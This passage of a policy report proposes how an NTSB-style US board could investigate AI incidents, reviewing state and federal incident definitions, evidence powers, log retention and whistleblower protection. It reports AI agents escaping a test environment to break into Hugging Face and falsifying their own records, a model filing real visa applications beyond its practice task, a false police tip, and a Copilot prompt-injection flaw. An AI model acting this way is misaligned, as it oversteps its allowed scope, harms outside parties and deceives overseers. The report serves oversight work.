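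### How American laws and bills define an incident

Investigators will hear about many events through developers' reports, so the legal definition of an incident affects which cases reach them. California's and New York's laws, and the main federal bills, specify what developers must report, but none of them requires officials to investigate the causes of the incidents they learn about.

Legislators can define an incident by its effects or by what the model or an intruder did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) takes the effects-based approach, and California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, mostly does too. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, unauthorised access to a model's weights or a developer's loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" under SB 53 only if it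 causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

SB 53 covers deception even when it causes no harm, but only if the model deceived its own developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

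New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same definition, and Illinois has adopted it too. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident and New York gives them 72 hours. Both periods start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly has longer to report. In July, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic detected the tip only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. If the tip had been reportable under New York's rule, Anthropic's 72 hours would have started in late September.

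The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement for stolen weights and for loss of control, and keeps New York's 72-hour deadline. But it does not define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it never lost control of agents it eventually switched off. The bill would also bar states from adding their own incident-reporting obligations. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed on 19 November to let states keep stricter rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026). A week later, she had not published new bill text.

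The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) attaches a heavier consequence to its definition, because the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut a model down once a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended conduct by a model counts if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. No harm is necessary if a model resists shutdown, hides what it is doing from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. However, nothing counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.)

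A breach identical to Hugging Face's therefore would not appear to trigger the government's emergency power, as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* points out. The drafters probably did not have such an event in mind. The posted text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026). But when the sponsors announced the bill on 23 July, they cited the breach as an example of the risks it would address.

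A lawyer might argue that the exclusion does not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and the agents had left theirs by the time they reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI could still rely on the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

It makes sense to exclude some behaviour in tests, because developers provoke models into misbehaving so that they can fix the faults, and they might test less if every provoked failure could lead to a shutdown order. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) has a better exclusion. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who also co-sponsored the Kill Switch Act, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June. It would give developers seven days to report a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, get round safeguards or gain unauthorised access. They could leave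 out behaviour in a test only if the test was designed to provoke it, the model was not in commercial use, and the behaviour did not suggest that the model would do the same once deployed.

Moran's bill is also the broadest. It would count an attempt to steal model weights if the attempt had a credible chance of success, and a serious near miss that avoided harm only by luck. A developer would even have to report discovering that its model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon. The government should know about such capabilities, but they are not events, and a board that had to investigate each one would end up doing the work of a model evaluator.

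The bill gives the commerce secretary 180 days to decide, by regulation, which models it covers. That deadline may be optimistic. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points to a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents to the government. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident.

### Four events under the definitions

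A case Anthropic disclosed in October illustrates the differences. According to Hoefer, a model under test was meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had never been compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

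The table compares this event and the Hugging Face breach with two invented ones. In one, outside hackers steal a copy of a released model's weights from its developer's servers, and nobody has yet used the weights to hurt anyone. In the other, a man takes his own life after a chatbot built on a frontier model encourages him to. The table assumes that each bill passes as introduced and that the developer and model are large enough for the bill to apply.

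| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Californian officials say no; no injuries, and doubtful evidence of a higher catastrophic risk | Probably yes, as loss of control | Probably no, because it arose from a structured test | Probably yes; the agents gained unauthorised access, and the test's purpose was not to provoke an attack on an outside company |
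| Visa applications | No; no injuries and no known deception of the developer | Unclear; depends on the meaning of loss of control | Probably no, because the model was under test | Unclear; the model left its practice task, but used a public website |
| Theft of weights | Not until someone dies or suffers injury as a result | Yes; unauthorised access is enough | No; it covers a model that obtains its own weights, but not a human thief | Yes; even a credible attempt counts |
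| Death linked to a chatbot | Probably no; harmful advice is hard to call loss of control, and one death is not a catastrophe | Probably no, for the same reasons | Probably no; fewer than ten deaths, and an unintended goal would be hard to show | Probably no, unless the commerce secretary adds such events by regulation |

In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The agency later said that the law was not intended to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced a separate investigation.

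The breach could have qualified only as deception. The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described the law as covering incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention that the breach might qualify as deception.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had analyzed the deception rule in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the exception for tests of deception would not apply because the test was meant to measure hacking skill. But they doubted that a breach with limited damage and no injuries showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow spoke 16 days before METR reported that some agents had falsified their own records, so some of the best evidence of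 deception was not yet public.

Arnold and Llerena object to such a definition because reports should give officials the facts they need to judge an event, but under SB 53 someone has to establish deception and increased risk before a report is due. Even OpenAI, which discloses such events voluntarily, now wants a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

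The visa applications did little damage, but a model that uses a live government website when its practice copy fails might do the same with a payment system. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance that would probably cover the episode. Under it, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the limits its operator had set, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The definition is not mainly meant for cases in which an attacker manipulated the agent. The guidance also defines a control near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An investigating board could borrow both definitions, because investigators can apply them before anyone knows how much harm an event has done.

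None of the American definitions clearly covers the chatbot death, the only death among the four events. The EU's definition of a serious incident could, since it includes deaths that a model led to indirectly. American legislators were thinking mainly of catastrophes and AI agents escaping human control, and they might reasonably leave single deaths to courts and consumer-protection agencies. But a safeguard that failed one user may be failing others, and a court hearing one family's case has no duty to look for other victims. A few similar deaths should be enough for an AI board to take a first look.

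### Opening too often and failing to open

A board can open a full investigation into an event from which it will learn little, which wastes public money and hurts a company for no good reason. It can also decline a case that would have exposed a dangerous fault. A company that is investigated needlessly will complain, but nobody may notice a missed case until the fault causes an accident. If a board responds mainly to complaints, it will gradually open too few cases.

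A preliminary inquiry, a short first look with a deadline, can reduce both errors. In a hypothetical example, a board receives 200 reports a year, 20 of which concern serious faults that only a full investigation would explain. A full investigation takes 40 staff-weeks and a preliminary inquiry takes four.

At first the board knows only what developers have reported, which may be very little. Under SB 53, a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the board opens full investigations only when a report looks alarming, it might investigate 12 of the serious cases and 36 of the others. If it relaxes that standard, it might investigate 18 of the serious cases and 72 of the others. Without more information, the board can miss fewer serious cases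 only by opening more needless investigations, and vice versa.

Now suppose the board applies the relaxed standard but first gives those 90 cases a preliminary inquiry. Investigators read some logs and talk to a few engineers. They then recommend full investigations of 16 of the 18 serious cases and only six of the 72 others.

| Opening rule | Full investigations | Needless investigations | Serious cases missed | Staff-weeks |
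|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict standard, no preliminary inquiry | 48 | 36 | 8 | 1,920 |
| Relaxed standard, no preliminary inquiry | 90 | 72 | 2 | 3,600 |
| Relaxed standard, then a preliminary inquiry | 22 | 6 | 4 | 1,240 |

Compared with the strict standard, the preliminary inquiry halves the number of missed cases and prevents 30 needless investigations. It misses two more of the serious cases than the relaxed standard alone does, but costs about a third as much.

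The improvement comes entirely from what investigators learn during the preliminary inquiry. If developers gave them nothing new, they would spend 360 staff-weeks on these inquiries and choose cases no better than under the strict standard. METR's first visit to OpenAI showed that a developer's own selection of records may not be enough, so the board needs the power to demand records during the preliminary inquiry as well as after it.

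The inquiry also needs a deadline. Without one, it could grow into a full investigation that the members never approved, or the board could use it to put off an awkward decision. Thirty days would often be enough, since METR needed only about a month for its whole review. Complicated cases could have one extension.

The law must also specify what happens if the board misses the deadline. The case should close, because if it opened automatically, investigators could get a full investigation by doing nothing. Automatic closure gives the developer a reason to stall, so the deadline should be paused while a developer is withholding records that the board has demanded. New evidence should be grounds for reopening the case.

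The board should skip the preliminary inquiry for kinds of events that are nearly always serious, because a first look would mostly cause delay. These probably include the theft of a frontier model's weights and an AI agent's break-in at another organisation. The law could require the board to investigate such events, as the NTSB must investigate plane crashes, and let it decide how much detail each case needs.

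### What the opening decision should contain

When the board opens a full investigation, it should publish a short document that states the event, the question, the period under review and the rule for widening the investigation's scope. For the Hugging Face breach, the event would be the intrusion by agents that OpenAI was running. "Safety at OpenAI" would be too broad, because an investigator could use it to demand almost any record and would never have to finish.

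An investigation should cover the company as well as its models. Investigators might ask how the agents got out of the test environment and why nobody at OpenAI stopped them sooner. After METR's review, Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that it was still an open question what OpenAI had known and when.

The investigators should choose which period to examine and explain their choice. In this case, a board would have had good reason to start with the warning signs in late May and continue until OpenAI had contained the agents. That period starts earlier and ends later than the one OpenAI set for METR.

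Investigators will sometimes find things they were not looking for, so they need a way to widen the case. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an earlier incident in which agents hijacked a German website in May. Investigators who came across that incident in OpenAI's logs should be able to add it to the case, since the same weakness might explain both incidents. They would have to explain to the members in writing why the two probably had a common cause, and the members would vote again. If the investigators found evidence of an unrelated offence, such as lying to shareholders, they should pass it to the agency responsible and return to the original question.

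## Obtaining the evidence

Once a board has opened a case, it needs legal powers to collect records, question people and examine the model. The NTSB already has most of these powers, so its statute and rules are a good starting point. But Congress and the board wrote them for wreckage, and logs are much easier to lose.

### Preserving evidence and notifying the developer

An airline must preserve evidence after a crash without waiting for an order. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Notification and Reporting of Aircraft Accidents or Incidents and Overdue Aircraft* requires the airline to notify the board immediately of an accident or a listed serious incident. The airline must keep the wreckage, the recordings and all internal documents about the event until the board releases them. Before the board takes custody, staff may move wreckage only to free people, prevent further damage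 to it or protect the public, and they must photograph or sketch its original position if they can.

An AI law could impose the same duty on a developer as soon as it has reason to suspect a reportable incident or near miss. The developer would still have to stop a dangerous agent quickly, but shutting down the temporary computer the agent runs on can erase its files. The developer should copy the files first if that doesn't prolong the danger. If copying would prolong it, the developer should record what it changed and when.

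The board also needs to be able to order companies to preserve evidence, because a developer may deny that an event was reportable and other companies may not know that they hold any. The chief investigator should be able to issue the order on the first day of a preliminary inquiry, without a vote. The order would require the developer to switch off automatic deletion for the relevant systems, but not to hand anything over. It should lapse soon after the board closes the case.

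After an initial assessment, the NTSB tells the organisations it expects to be affected how extensive its investigation will be. An AI developer should receive similar notice with the preservation order attached, so that it is already barred from deleting records when it learns of the inquiry.

Developers also have to report incidents. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposed that they notify the government within 24 hours of discovering one. His proposal applies only to models already released to the public, so it would not have covered the internal research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

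### Demanding documents and questioning staff

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena documents and witnesses from anywhere in the United States. If someone refuses to comply, it can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the court can punish continued refusal as contempt, according to the statute on GovInfo. The NTSB's investigation rules (2022) also allow investigators to copy relevant records of any date and subpoena the contents of personal electronic devices.

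In an AI case, the investigators may not know which records exist, so they should first demand an inventory of every system that recorded the agents' activity. The inventory should state who controls each system, how long it keeps data and what has already been deleted. The investigators should then ask for complete sets of records, not the developer's selection. They can check for gaps by sampling, as METR did with the agents' messages. A senior employee should have to swear that the company searched every system in the inventory.

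The NTSB can question witnesses under oath. A witness may bring one representative, who can be a lawyer but may not add to the testimony or argue for the interests of the witness's employer. The investigator can remove a representative who breaks these rules. An AI board should adopt the same rules, because an engineer may want to describe a manager's decision that the company's lawyers would rather not discuss.

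Investigators should usually read the logs and staff messages before the main interviews, so they can ask about particular decisions. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), for example, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. An investigator would want to know who gave each warning, who received it and what that person did next.

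### Entering premises and examining the model

NTSB investigators who show their credentials and a written notice can enter property where an accident happened or where wreckage lies, and do anything necessary to investigate. During reasonable hours, they can also inspect related records, processes, controls and facilities. An AI incident may have no obvious site, since the agents may run in one state, their supervisors may work in another and the damage may occur abroad. The law should therefore cover any place from which the developer ran, monitored or stored the model. Visiting an office can be useful even when all the records are electronic, because investigators can sit at the desk of the engineer who was on duty and see which alerts appeared on the screen.

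If a company refuses entry, the investigators will probably need a warrant. The Supreme Court generally requires one for inspections of businesses, except in industries that have long been closely regulated, and AI development has no such history. Congress should let a judge issue an inspection warrant quickly, without requiring evidence of a crime.

The NTSB alone decides how to test the wreckage, who tests it and who may watch. Since 2024 the law, published on GovInfo, has also let it demand the design data it needs to run its own simulations. An AI board needs equivalent control over tests of the model. It should get the version involved in the incident, with its safeguards set as they were at the time.

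Ortega recommends extensive "black-box" access, in which investigators send the model inputs and read its outputs, and some "white-box" access, in which they examine its internal workings. He explains that researchers could not yet reliably tell from a model's internals why it produced an output, so he would use white-box access mainly to speed up black-box tests. The law should let the board demand both kinds of access, because researchers' methods will improve.

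### Records held by other companies

In 2024 Congress also allowed the NTSB to demand recorded data from equipment manufacturers and their vendors, suppliers, subsidiaries and parent companies, along with any information needed to read it. In an AI case, the equivalent companies include the cloud provider that rented out the computers, the contractor that built the test environment and the businesses whose software the agents used.

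These companies may have records that the developer lacks. *Visibility into AI Agents (2024)* explains that the logs of whoever runs an agent are more useful for understanding its overall behaviour, while a tool provider's logs may show more about what the tool did. Investigators can also use outside copies to check the developer's records, which matters because some of OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own records.

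The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what some online services may give the government without a warrant, so cloud providers may object that they cannot lawfully hand over a customer's files. But the Act generally lets a business customer consent to disclosure, so the board should be able to order the developer to tell its cloud provider to release the files. The Act also lets government agencies require a provider to preserve records for 90 days, renewable once, which would give the board time to resolve the objection.

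The board should treat victims more gently. After a break-in, a company may wipe and rebuild its servers to get back to work, destroying the best record of what the agents did. The board could offer to copy the disks at its own expense and use a subpoena only if the company refuses. An American subpoena generally cannot compel victims abroad, such as Services Australia, so the board would need agreements with foreign governments.

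### The evidence that an AI agent leaves

Research on AI agents gives a fairly clear idea of what evidence to collect. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of an incident into three groups: how developers built the system, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how it observed, understood, decided or acted. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools.

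The researchers cite a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. A malicious email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and public notices described what had happened, but outsiders could not establish exactly why Copilot had followed the instructions. They would have needed the email as Copilot received it, Copilot's intermediate steps and reasoning, and a history of changes to Microsoft's defences.

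Logs should record how an agent used each tool, not just which tools it had. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)* lists four possible failures: the tool may malfunction, or the agent may choose the wrong tool, give it the wrong input, or use several tools in the wrong order. If a log records only "used web browser", investigators could not tell which of these to fix.

The table lists the main evidence and suggests how long developers should keep it when no incident is known. After an incident, they should keep everything relevant until the board releases it.

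| Evidence | What it can show | How it is lost | Suggested minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version and settings | How the model behaves in the same situation | The developer deletes a retired model, or updates it under the same name | Two years after last use |
| System instructions and the software connecting the model to its tools | What the developer told the agent to do and what it could reach | Engineers overwrite old versions | As long as the model |
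| Logs of actions and reasoning text | The order of events and the agent's stated reasons | Retention limits expire; temporary computers shut down | One year for internal tests and high-risk uses |
| Training and evaluation records | Whether training encouraged the behaviour, and whether earlier tests revealed it | Staff delete intermediate versions and data to save space | As long as the model |
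| Monitoring alerts | When the developer could have noticed | Alerts expire, or staff change the settings that trigger them | One year, including the settings |
| Staff messages about tests and safety | Who knew what, and who decided | Messages delete themselves; the company closes departing employees' accounts | One year |

The one-year minimum allows for incidents that take months to surface, as the visa applications and the Services Australia breach did. Under a 30-day limit, the evidence in both cases could have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies.

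Keeping logs for thirty days may still be reasonable for ordinary conversations, since users have a strong interest in deletion. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping them longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making financial decisions or using someone's shopping account. OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements with some approved business customers under which they generally store nothing. Incidents involving these customers may be impossible to investigate fully, so developers should not offer such terms for the riskiest uses.

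Storing old models is cheap. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training data can take up far more space, but a developer could keep a list of exactly which data it used and delete only what it could get again. Theft of the stored weights is a greater concern, so developers should encrypt retired models and keep them offline.

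### Why a rerun may not repeat the event

Investigators will want to give the model the same task again to see whether it does the same thing, but it may not. A language model writes one fragment of text at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. Investigators can remove most of this variation by using the same settings and the same random seed, which is a number that fixes the sequence of random choices. Small differences can remain because computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests a chip is handling.

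These differences add up over a long task. Suppose an agent makes 500 decisions, each with an independent 99% chance of coming out as it did before. The chance that the whole run repeats is less than 1%. The victim may also have fixed the weakness that let the agents in, and hundreds of agents that exchanged messages in July would not exchange them in the same order again. A model may behave differently, too, if it recognises the exercise as a reconstruction.

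Investigators can learn a lot without repeating the event exactly. The logs are the main evidence of what happened, and reruns can help explain why. For example, investigators might recreate the moment before an agent decided to break in and run the model 200 times from there. Suppose it attempts a break-in 30 times with a safeguard switched off, and only twice with it on. Chance is very unlikely to explain this gap, so the investigators can conclude that the missing safeguard made a break-in much more likely, though they cannot be sure that the safeguard would have stopped that particular agent.

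A developer cannot disprove a log of an attempted break-in by showing that its model behaved well in a rerun. Even if the model attempted no break-ins in 200 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 150 attempts among 10,000 agents.

With white-box access, investigators can also feed the recorded text back into the model and calculate how probable the agent's actual next step was. A high probability would suggest that the step was typical of the model in that situation. An extremely low probability could mean that the event was a fluke, that part of the log is missing, or that the developer supplied the wrong version of the model.

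Investigators should treat the agent's reasoning text with more caution. It may contain an explicit plan, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action. Investigators should therefore check it against what the agent did.

Causes that lie in a model's training are the hardest to establish. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI had all its records and still found no single cause. It concluded that several changes, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem. An outside board could test this kind of explanation by retraining a model without one of the changes, but retraining a frontier model could cost more than the board's annual budget. The board would often have to experiment on smaller models and say how uncertain the result was.

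### Protecting secrets without withholding evidence

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this evidence from the public, but few of them justify keeping it from investigators.

The NTSB can share a company's trade secrets with other agencies and congressional committees on request, and with a court that protects their confidentiality. It can also publish them to protect health and safety, but it normally has to let the company comment first, and its rules require at least ten days' notice. The company has to mark each page that it considers secret. An AI developer might mark every page, so a board investigating AI developers should also ask for a reason. The board could usually report that a training method had rewarded cheating without publishing the method. Under the NTSB's rules, the company can object to publication, whereas in August OpenAI could remove non-public information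 from METR's report.

The weights need stricter protection, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Ezell and colleagues suggest letting investigators use a model on the developer's premises or through a specially built connection. On-site inspection is safer for the weights. Investigators would bring their own tests, run them on a computer with no internet connection and take away only the results. The developer should not be able to see which questions they ask, since that might reveal the direction of the inquiry.

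To detect tampering, the board could record a cryptographic hash of the model on the first day. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The investigators could check it before each test without keeping a copy of the weights. This matters because a government store of every developer's models would attract foreign spies.

Users' conversations may contain medical details, business plans or confessions. The board should search only for conversations connected to the incident, replace names with codes before most staff read them, and delete its copies when the case and any related lawsuits are over. For publication, it could follow the NTSB's rule on cockpit recordings. The NTSB never releases the audio but publishes the parts of the transcript that bear on the accident. The law should also bar the board from giving police conversations about unrelated offences,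 because police could otherwise use an investigation to get evidence without a warrant.

Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an engineer can't refuse to say what she saw just because she told the company's lawyer. A company that takes part in an NTSB investigation agrees to tell the board about any internal review of the accident and hand over the findings. The company has to identify any privileged passages, and the board then decides whether they are relevant and whether it needs to publish them.

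An AI developer might refuse such terms for fear that showing a privileged document to the board would let plaintiffs demand it too. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else, and it could do the same for developers. If the developer and the board disagreed about whether a document was privileged, a judge or a lawyer outside the investigation should read it before the board does.

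Investigating classified work requires secure rooms and staff with security clearances. A developer should not be able to keep the board away merely by saying that the armed forces use a model. The agency that classified the work should have to confirm the claim in writing within a few days and identify the records it covers. Cleared staff could then examine those records while their colleagues continued with the rest. If the board had to leave classified findings out of its report, it should say so and give the full version to the congressional committees that oversee secret programmes.

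### Protecting staff who speak

A subpoena helps only when investigators know whom to question, and they may need an employee to tell them. In 2024 the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) points out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law. But in 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

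California's SB 53 covers some of these warnings. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the law's protection to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happened to see an alarming log might not be protected.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Chuck Grassley, would protect more people. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). They could report security weaknesses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger, even if that failure broke no law. An employee who suffered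 retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*.

The bill has not passed. It went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee in May 2025, and the committee had taken no action by June 2026. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending in early November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January. A new version may have a better chance, because Democrats will then control the Senate and three of the senators who introduced the bill with Grassley are Democrats.

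A new version should name the investigating board among the bodies to which employees can safely report. Legisletter mentions Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's own boss, and a board that does not regulate anyone might not count as a regulator. The law should also protect employees who give the board trade secrets in confidence. A 2016 federal law already protects people who disclose trade secrets this way to report a suspected violation of the law, but a near miss may not involve a violation.

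Retaliation is difficult to prove because an employer can usually find another reason for a dismissal. In January, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. To address this problem, several federal whistleblower laws require employees to show only that their report contributed to the dismissal. The employer then has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

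### Penalties for destroying evidence

The NTSB's own penalties would not deter a frontier developer. Under the U.S. Code, breaking the board's rules on preserving aircraft evidence carries a fine of up to $1,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation. A full year of violations would cost up to $365,000, less than the value of the computing that OpenAI gave METR for one review. Anyone who knowingly conceals or withholds part of a crashed aircraft, or property that was on board, can go to prison for up to ten years, but that offence does not cover a company's logs.

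A general federal law partly fills the gap, with up to 20 years in prison for destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation. Prosecutors must prove that intent, so a developer that simply left automatic deletion running might escape punishment. An AI law should therefore add a fine for failing to preserve records, whatever the reason, and make it large enough to matter to a company of that size. It should reduce the fine for a company that promptly reports the loss and helps investigators find copies, because they may still be able to recover the records from a cloud provider's backup before that is overwritten too.

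## Reaching a finding and getting it acted on

Once investigators have the records, they need to turn them into an account of what happened that the developer, the victims and other companies can check. A safety board can only recommend changes, so others have to act on its findings.

### From a timeline to causes

Investigators should begin by building a single timeline. They should convert every timestamp to one clock, cite the record behind each entry, and mark any entry that depends on an AI agent's own account, which may be false. The timeline should include both what the agents did and what people at the company could have seen at the time.

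Investigators should then write down the competing explanations and what each one predicts. The agents might have attacked Hugging Face because of how their instructions were worded, because training had taught them to look for shortcuts, or because a few agents found a way in and told the rest. More than one of these explanations may be right. If the wording mattered most, agents given different instructions in reruns should attack much less often. If a few agents spread the idea through messages, agents that never received those messages should rarely have attacked.

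A good report also looks for causes beyond the people closest to the accident. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight because four bolts were missing. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board traced the missing bolts to Boeing's failure to adequately train and supervise the factory staff who removed and refitted parts. It also criticised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation, for failing to make Boeing fix repeated problems with that process.

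An AI board could ask similar questions at four levels.

| Level | Questions in the Hugging Face case | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Why did the agents break in, and why did some falsify records? | Logs, reruns, training records |
| Team | Who set up the test, switched off protections and watched the alerts? | Settings, alert history, interviews |
| Company | Why did nobody act on the signs in late May? | Emails, meeting notes, release schedules |
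| Regulator | What did officials know, and what did the law let them do? | Incident reports, official letters, reporting thresholds |

Investigators should state in the report how confident they are in each answer. They may never find out exactly why a model attacked, but they can still establish that the test environment had a way out and recommend closing it.

NTSB investigators work in groups, and each group's chair writes a factual report. The companies taking part check it for accuracy, and the board puts it in a public file called the docket. The staff then analyse the facts without the companies, although companies and the public can add their own analyses to the docket. Finally, the board's five members debate the staff's draft at a public meeting and vote on the cause, the recommendations and any changes to the draft, as the NTSB (2024) explains in its guidance for companies. The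 members do this only for important cases. In 2025 they voted on 18 reports and left the staff to issue the other 1,418.

An AI board could follow the same steps. It might give the developer two weeks to propose factual corrections and identify trade secrets, then publish the proposed corrections and say which ones its staff accepted. The members might need to discuss some details in private, such as a weakness that other attackers could still use, but they could vote in public.

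### The party system

The NTSB has about 400 employees and can't keep an expert on every aircraft, so it invites the companies involved to supply engineers. The organisations that take part are called parties. By law, the FAA is always a party, and the board chooses the others, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. After a major crash, more than 100 specialists from as many as a dozen parties may work on the case, according to an older edition of the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual*.

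The parties' engineers work under the board's investigators and help only with finding the facts. The board excludes lawyers, insurers and anyone who represents people claiming damages. It also expects parties not to discuss the accident with the press. Under its guidance, being a party "confers no rights", so a company can't insist on taking part.

Boeing's engineers may be the only people who know why a part was designed the way it was, but Boeing may also be sued over that part. Defenders of the system told Salon (1999) that every party has a conflict of interest, so the findings are balanced. An airline and a manufacturer each have good reason to point out the other's mistakes. Critics answered that the board did too little to make parties disclose information that could incriminate them.

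The board's chairman, Jim Hall, asked RAND, a nonprofit research institute, to examine the problem. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) found that the system worked well in most circumstances, but warned that its inherent conflicts of interest could damage an investigation or make people doubt it. The report also found that the board's staff lacked training, equipment and facilities.

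The researchers were more worried than before because crashes had become more expensive for companies and the board's findings more important in lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 report *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)* describes their main proposal, which was to have academics and private consultants take part in investigations as fully as the companies do, instead of only answering occasional questions. The board would first survey government laboratories, universities and independent companies to see which could help, then sign agreements with those organizations before the next crash.

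Hall blamed the White House budget office for the shortage of staff, saying it had ignored his repeated requests for more investigators. Flight International reported that RAND had also called the board "insular" for not using outside experts. By 2007 the board had a formal agreement with NASA, worked closely with several military laboratories and regularly consulted academics. But none of these experts took part as fully as manufacturers, airlines and pilots' unions did, so the board had adopted only part of RAND's proposal.

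### Who could check a developer's explanation

An AI board would depend on the developer even more than the NTSB depends on Boeing. OpenAI designed, trained, tested and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and there was no equivalent of an airline or pilots' union to challenge its account. The developer's engineers should still help, because they know what the company's internal tools record and why a training run was set up the way it was. But the board would need other people who could tell when the engineers' explanation was incomplete.

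The board could, for example, admit Hugging Face's engineers but not the company's lawyers. The engineers had their own logs of the intrusion and a strong interest in finding out how it happened. A cloud provider could send engineers on the same terms.

Engineers at rival developers know the most about training frontier models, so they could tell the board whether a safeguard was standard practice or whether an explanation made technical sense. However, their employers might gain from a damaging report, and the engineers could learn trade secrets from the logs. Rivals might also defend a dangerous practice because they follow it themselves. The board should therefore send several developers general questions in writing and not let their staff see the evidence.

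Outside laboratories would be better for the detailed analysis. METR and Redwood have already analysed agents' behaviour inside a developer, and university researchers could test whether a smaller model fails in the same way. Few outside laboratories have trained a frontier model, so they might miss something an insider would notice. They would also need contracts, computing power and, for some cases, security clearances. RAND's advice to arrange these before an accident suits AI, because negotiating them could easily take longer than METR's August review.

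On the most important questions, the board could ask the developer and an outside laboratory to analyse the same records separately. If they disagreed, its own staff could concentrate on finding out why.

### Probable cause and disagreement

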